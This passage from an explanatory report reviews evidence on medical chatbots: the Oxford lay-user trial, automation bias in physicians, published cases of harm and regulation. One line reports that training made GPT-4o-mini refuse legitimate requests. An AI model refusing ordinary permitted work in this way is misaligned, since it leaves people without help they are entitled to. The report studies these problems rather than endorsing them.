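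| Taking the majority of three runs | Three chatbots, in Georgian | Acceptable choice of antibiotic, of 30 | 21 | 23 |

The first two remedies, from Chen and colleagues' study, had the largest effects. With permission to refuse alone, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests. Adding the reminder led to more rejections, but someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall, and a patient who believes that Tylenol is a different drug can't supply it. Training doesn't depend on the user, but it can make a model refuse legitimate requests. After training, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20.

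In the study by Singh and colleagues, rewriting roughly halved the gap between patients' and clinicians' wording, while telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke closed only 14% of it. But the rewriting model sometimes invented plausible details, and accuracy on the clinical versions fell by about a point.

Giving models the handout is the closest of these tests to retrieval, in which software finds a guideline and gives it to the model. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that errors fell from 68% to 63% when models also received a description of the wound-care procedure, and to 55% when they received the handout as well. But with the procedure, models more often gave instructions too early, because they had the next steps but no information about whether the patient had finished the current one. Retrieved passages don't always help. In the Penn State contest,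 medical professionals and students nearly always preferred the answers Gemini 1.5 Pro gave without them. The dental study doesn't show whether retrieval helps, because nobody gave the chatbots the Scottish guidance.

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, the majority of three runs is right about 90% of the time. If it is right only 16% of the time, as GPT-5.2 was on the asthma case, the majority is right just 7% of the time. Most of the errors in Georgian were consistent. The verdict varied between runs in only four of the 30 sets, so at least five of the nine wrong drug choices were wrong in all three runs. In English, taking the majority lowered the number of acceptable choices from 30 to 29.

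Asking users for details before answering has clearer benefits for their satisfaction than for accuracy. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google assistant that does this. In a randomised study, people who didn't know which assistant they were using rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary one. They asked their own health questions, and most couldn't check whether the advice was correct.

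Yang and Wu found that after Qwen asked for a fact, it went on to give a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases if it received that fact and 57.1% if it received a random one. This difference could be due to chance, and the chosen facts did not reliably produce more correct diagnoses. In *MedRoundsQA*, longer consultations made models' questions more relevant, but diagnostic accuracy barely improved beyond a short interview. An extra question improves an answer only if it uncovers a fact that changes the advice. Asking the person with back pain what other medicines they take would reveal the warfarin, but ten questions about the pain might not.

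## What happens when people act on unchecked answers

Suppose a study finds that a model and physicians give the same answer to 95% of vignettes. Someone with a bad headache might conclude that the model's advice is safe to follow. That conclusion depends on four further assumptions:

1. The user tells the model the facts that matter.
2. The model answers well on those facts, in whatever words the user chooses.
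3. The user picks out the good advice from everything the model writes.
4. The user acts on it.

When researchers paste a complete vignette into the model, they test only part of the second assumption. If each of the four steps goes right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all four go right only 52% of the time. A failed step doesn't always do harm, since someone who misreads the advice may still go to hospital out of worry. But a high score for the model alone is weak evidence of how often its users do the right thing.

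### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the first three assumptions with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that start at home, from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, which could be self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

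Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

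The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. In every comparison, an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
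| The user, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, though its success rate was still below half. It was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, and only 43% of their answers were correct. All four tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, so even users who gave the model every fact and followed its advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice.

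### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation with users than when they had the full scenario. Users then named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had in conversation, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

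The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Two others focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

Two people given the brain haemorrhage scenario used GPT-4o, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

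Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of haemorrhage, so some difference between the answers was reasonable. The advice to lie down was still unreasonable, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A physician would have asked when the headache started, and the first user had no way of knowing that the question mattered.

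Users lost more correct answers when they chose among the models' suggestions, and choosing at random would have worked almost as well. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list. When asked to justify a choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

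The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop from the first row of the table to the last. A longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition, and a model answering alone can list several possibilities, while most users named only one or two. This doesn't explain why the control group did better, because the same rule applied to everyone.

The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), attributes the risk to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". The trial also found that users often left a relevant condition out of their answers even though the model had shown it to them. Some users corrected the model. In the kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the user guided it to the right conclusion.

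### Acted symptoms and old models

The trial's participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 each to respond to scenarios, and someone reading about a headache has less reason to keep asking questions than someone who has one. A real patient can also notice new symptoms and answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But fear and pain make it harder to write a clear message, and participants had a tidy description to draw on. It isn't obvious whether real patients would do better or worse overall.

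The age of the models is a more serious objection. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* already called the trial's models out of date when it reported the results. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge caused only some of the failures. A better model would help most if it asked for the missing facts and made its main recommendation hard to overlook. Some 2026 models are much better at recognising that a case lacks information, at least when researchers tell them to check for gaps.

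Tests with simulated users can't show how real people will act on a model's answers. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different scenarios. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, their choice of care was either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, while real users' choices varied much more.

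Part of the problem may be that simulated patients are too cooperative. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* had six models diagnose 1,273 exam cases, either from a single message or through conversation. The format changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points when the simulated patient was neutral, but accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the patient had cognitive biases. For example, a patient who is sure that a pain is only stress may describe it in a way that leads the model to the same conclusion.

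Trials of newer models with people are under way or finished. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial comparing DeepSeek with a search engine, was registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology and is listed as completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. It was designed to compare people's answers with and without help, and to compare them with DeepSeek's own answers and physicians' decisions. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences, is recruiting people to test a structured chatbot against an ordinary one. It is a response to the Oxford result, which its designers attribute to incomplete accounts of symptoms and poor interpretation of the advice.

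Some evidence suggests that a different design helps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems among 802 US adults preparing for a medical appointment. Some used an assistant from Google that gathers a person's medical context and builds a list of questions for the clinician. Others used a chatbot based on the same model, with minimal instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which system was which rated the assistant's conversations higher, and so did the users.

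This suggests that instructions can improve a conversation even when the model stays the same. But an appointment was already planned, so the study didn't test whether people would seek care when they needed it. The clinicians' ratings were also not significantly correlated with the users' ratings, so a satisfied user may not have been well advised. Similarly, in the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend models for medical purposes, although they had done no better at judging urgency and worse at naming conditions.

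The fourth assumption, that people act on the advice, has the least evidence. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* cites experiments in which people were less willing to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician. Those experiments mostly recorded what people intended to do, and someone who intends to ignore a chatbot may still put off calling a doctor after reading a reassuring answer.

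### Physicians who work with a model

A physician should do better at the third step, because recognising a bad suggestion takes medical knowledge. But an early trial found that physicians also made little use of good suggestions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases with their usual resources, and randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

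The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is common. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that people often override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts are the most likely to do so.

Newer work shows physicians making both kinds of mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a program that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with links to its sources. In the trial with physicians, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source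 supported it, and could change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

In 48 cases, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). The rate depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
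|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The figures in the bottom row come from small groups, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the sources may have seemed supportive partly because the physician was already persuaded. Still, these physicians had just examined the evidence, as careful users are supposed to, and most who thought it supported a wrong answer accepted that answer.

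The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Physicians scored 82.6% using their own judgment, so they would have done better by copying every CORA answer. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had the right one, which lowered their score more than the 17 wrong suggestions they accepted. Choosing the better of the two answers every time would have given 94%. Telling physicians to trust models less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

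How often a model is wrong determines which kind of error matters more. Suppose physicians are right 71% of the time on their own, respond to right and wrong suggestions at the rates in this study, and use a model whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The gains and losses then balance when the model is right about 57% of the time. Below that, its suggestions do harm on average. Physicians and models tend to err on the same hard cases, so this is only a rough guide. Even when a model helps on average, a patient can be worse off because their physician abandoned a correct diagnosis.

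### Training doesn't remove automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects against it. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

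| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six vignettes, but ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, first-choice accuracy on the affected cases must have been about 29 percentage points lower, or about 37 after the researchers' statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the wrong advice presumably misled an even larger share of the physicians who read it.

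Every physician in the Pakistani trial could use the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed help is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below that baseline. The Pakistani trial also used an unusually high error rate. Wrong advice in half the cases would do more damage than occasional mistakes, but it might also make physicians suspicious. They have less reason to check for errors when a model is nearly always right.

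*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment that shows how such trust can build up. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
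| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were single categories on a standard scale, without the fluent explanation a language model would add. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but this experiment suggests that a hospital can't rely on a senior physician to catch every error.

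### Documented harm

In 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him (*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*). He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man recovered after treatment.

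The physicians never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was true for a different purpose. That would be a failure of the first two steps, because ChatGPT lacked the information that he meant food and didn't request it.

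Saenger and colleagues (2024) reported another case, in which a man who had double vision after a heart procedure consulted ChatGPT and delayed getting help. The cause turned out to be a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke.

Cases like these show that people have been harmed after following a chatbot's answer and how it can happen, but not how often. Physicians write up unusual cases, and bromide poisoning is so rare today that it would have been worth a report even if ChatGPT hadn't been involved. If a woman with appendicitis waits two extra days because a chatbot mentioned indigestion, her case probably won't appear in any journal, and her surgeon may never learn why she waited. Journals are also unlikely to report on someone who went to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice.

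OpenAI reported that over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so even a tiny risk would harm many people. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, that would be 300 people. A handful of published cases would be consistent with that rate or with one a hundred times lower.

Error rates also don't measure what happens to people who act on the answers. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT the kind of incomplete questions people ask about their own symptoms. Experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct. But the researchers didn't follow anyone who had received such an answer, so they couldn't count missed diagnoses or delayed treatment. Researchers who found unsafe answers in public health information didn't follow the people who received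 them either.

### When the alternative isn't a physician

Many people who ask a model can't see a physician that day, or can't afford to. For them, whether the model is better than a search engine, a relative or nothing matters more than whether it is as good as a physician. The Oxford trial made roughly this comparison, and the 2024 models offered no advantage. However, its control group could read the National Health Service's website, which is free, reliable and in their own language. Someone without a comparable source might benefit more from a model, but might also be harmed more by its mistakes, because a clinic that is hours away is less likely to catch them in time.

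Tools designed for the task may do better than general chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI platform for assessing symptoms, which looked at both what people intended to do and the care they went on to use. After using the platform, people were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Unlike an empty chat box, a symptom assessment platform can ask everyone set questions, which addresses the first step.

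Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from clinics where the model assists a clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. A model read the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged possible errors. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research.

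In the Kenyan clinics, the clinician decided first and the model then checked the decision for mistakes. A false alarm takes the clinician a moment to consider. If the model misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless clinicians become careless because they expect an alert. In most of the experiments on automation bias, the model instead proposed an answer and the physician was supposed to find the mistake.

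*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, by Tao, Zhou, Ding and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with real patients in China. Some patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. They rated communication with the physician as easier than patients who hadn't used PreA did (3.99 compared with 3.44). The researchers also checked whether physicians were copying PreA's assessments. The physicians' notes for the two groups didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans, and a program that predicted from the notes which patients had used PreA did little better than guessing.

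This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's suggestions wholesale. It can't rule out that a few followed a wrong one, because rare errors would barely change the average set of notes. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot improved anyone's diagnosis. If physicians made the same decisions with and without PreA, the benefit was in how the visit went.

### Which kinds of checking have evidence

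The most thorough check is to have a physician watch every conversation. Physicians did this in the Boston clinic where AMIE, Google's system, questioned patients before their appointments, and they could stop any chat. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. If 3% of chats were dangerous enough to need stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops among 98 patients. Constant supervision also takes up the physician time that a chatbot is supposed to save.

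Citations can help readers judge whether an answer is right. In the dermatology study, when a majority of physicians judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when no source did. A physician can reasonably doubt an answer that lacks support. But about one in 14 answers with apparent support were still wrong, and physicians were least likely to resist those errors. Patients would probably find them even harder to spot, because they are less able to judge medical sources.

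*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which showing the reasons for an AI's suggestion didn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes in its account of recent trials that training may help physicians benefit more from a model. But the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled them.

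Physicians in the dermatology study gave their own answer before they saw the model's, and they resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. All of them answered first, so the study doesn't show whether doing so made them more resistant.

The usual safeguard for the public is a line in the answer advising the reader to consult a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often 27 models included this advice in answers about mental health, using 855 answers per model. The share ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. Among newer models, it was 79.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reminders that the model is not a doctor have become rare in some product lines. They appeared in 47.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 0.4% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

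Some of these questions came from clinicians, who have little need for the reminder to see a doctor. How much it protects other readers is unknown, because the study examined what the models wrote and not what readers did. Nearly every answer includes the reminder, so readers can't use it to tell which answers are dangerous. It is also inadequate for the person with the sudden headache, who needs to go to hospital immediately.

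### What the law requires

In the United States and the European Union, the rules for medical devices depend largely on what a company intends its product to do. Software marketed for diagnosing patients can count as a device, so its maker may have to show regulators that it is safe and effective. A general chatbot can answer the same diagnostic questions without facing those requirements if its maker doesn't present it as a diagnostic tool. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

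A 2016 US law exempts some software for health professionals, but not software for patients, from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Products that cite their sources fit this description well. But the dermatology study gives reason to doubt that being able to review the basis is enough, since its physicians reviewed the sources and still abandoned correct answers.

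The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. It will require companies to design high-risk systems, including many medical devices that use AI, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. As of December 2026, the requirement did not yet apply to medical devices.

Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals in California that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to disclose it and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, but the law sets no standard for how thorough that review must be. Since January 2026, the state has also barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.
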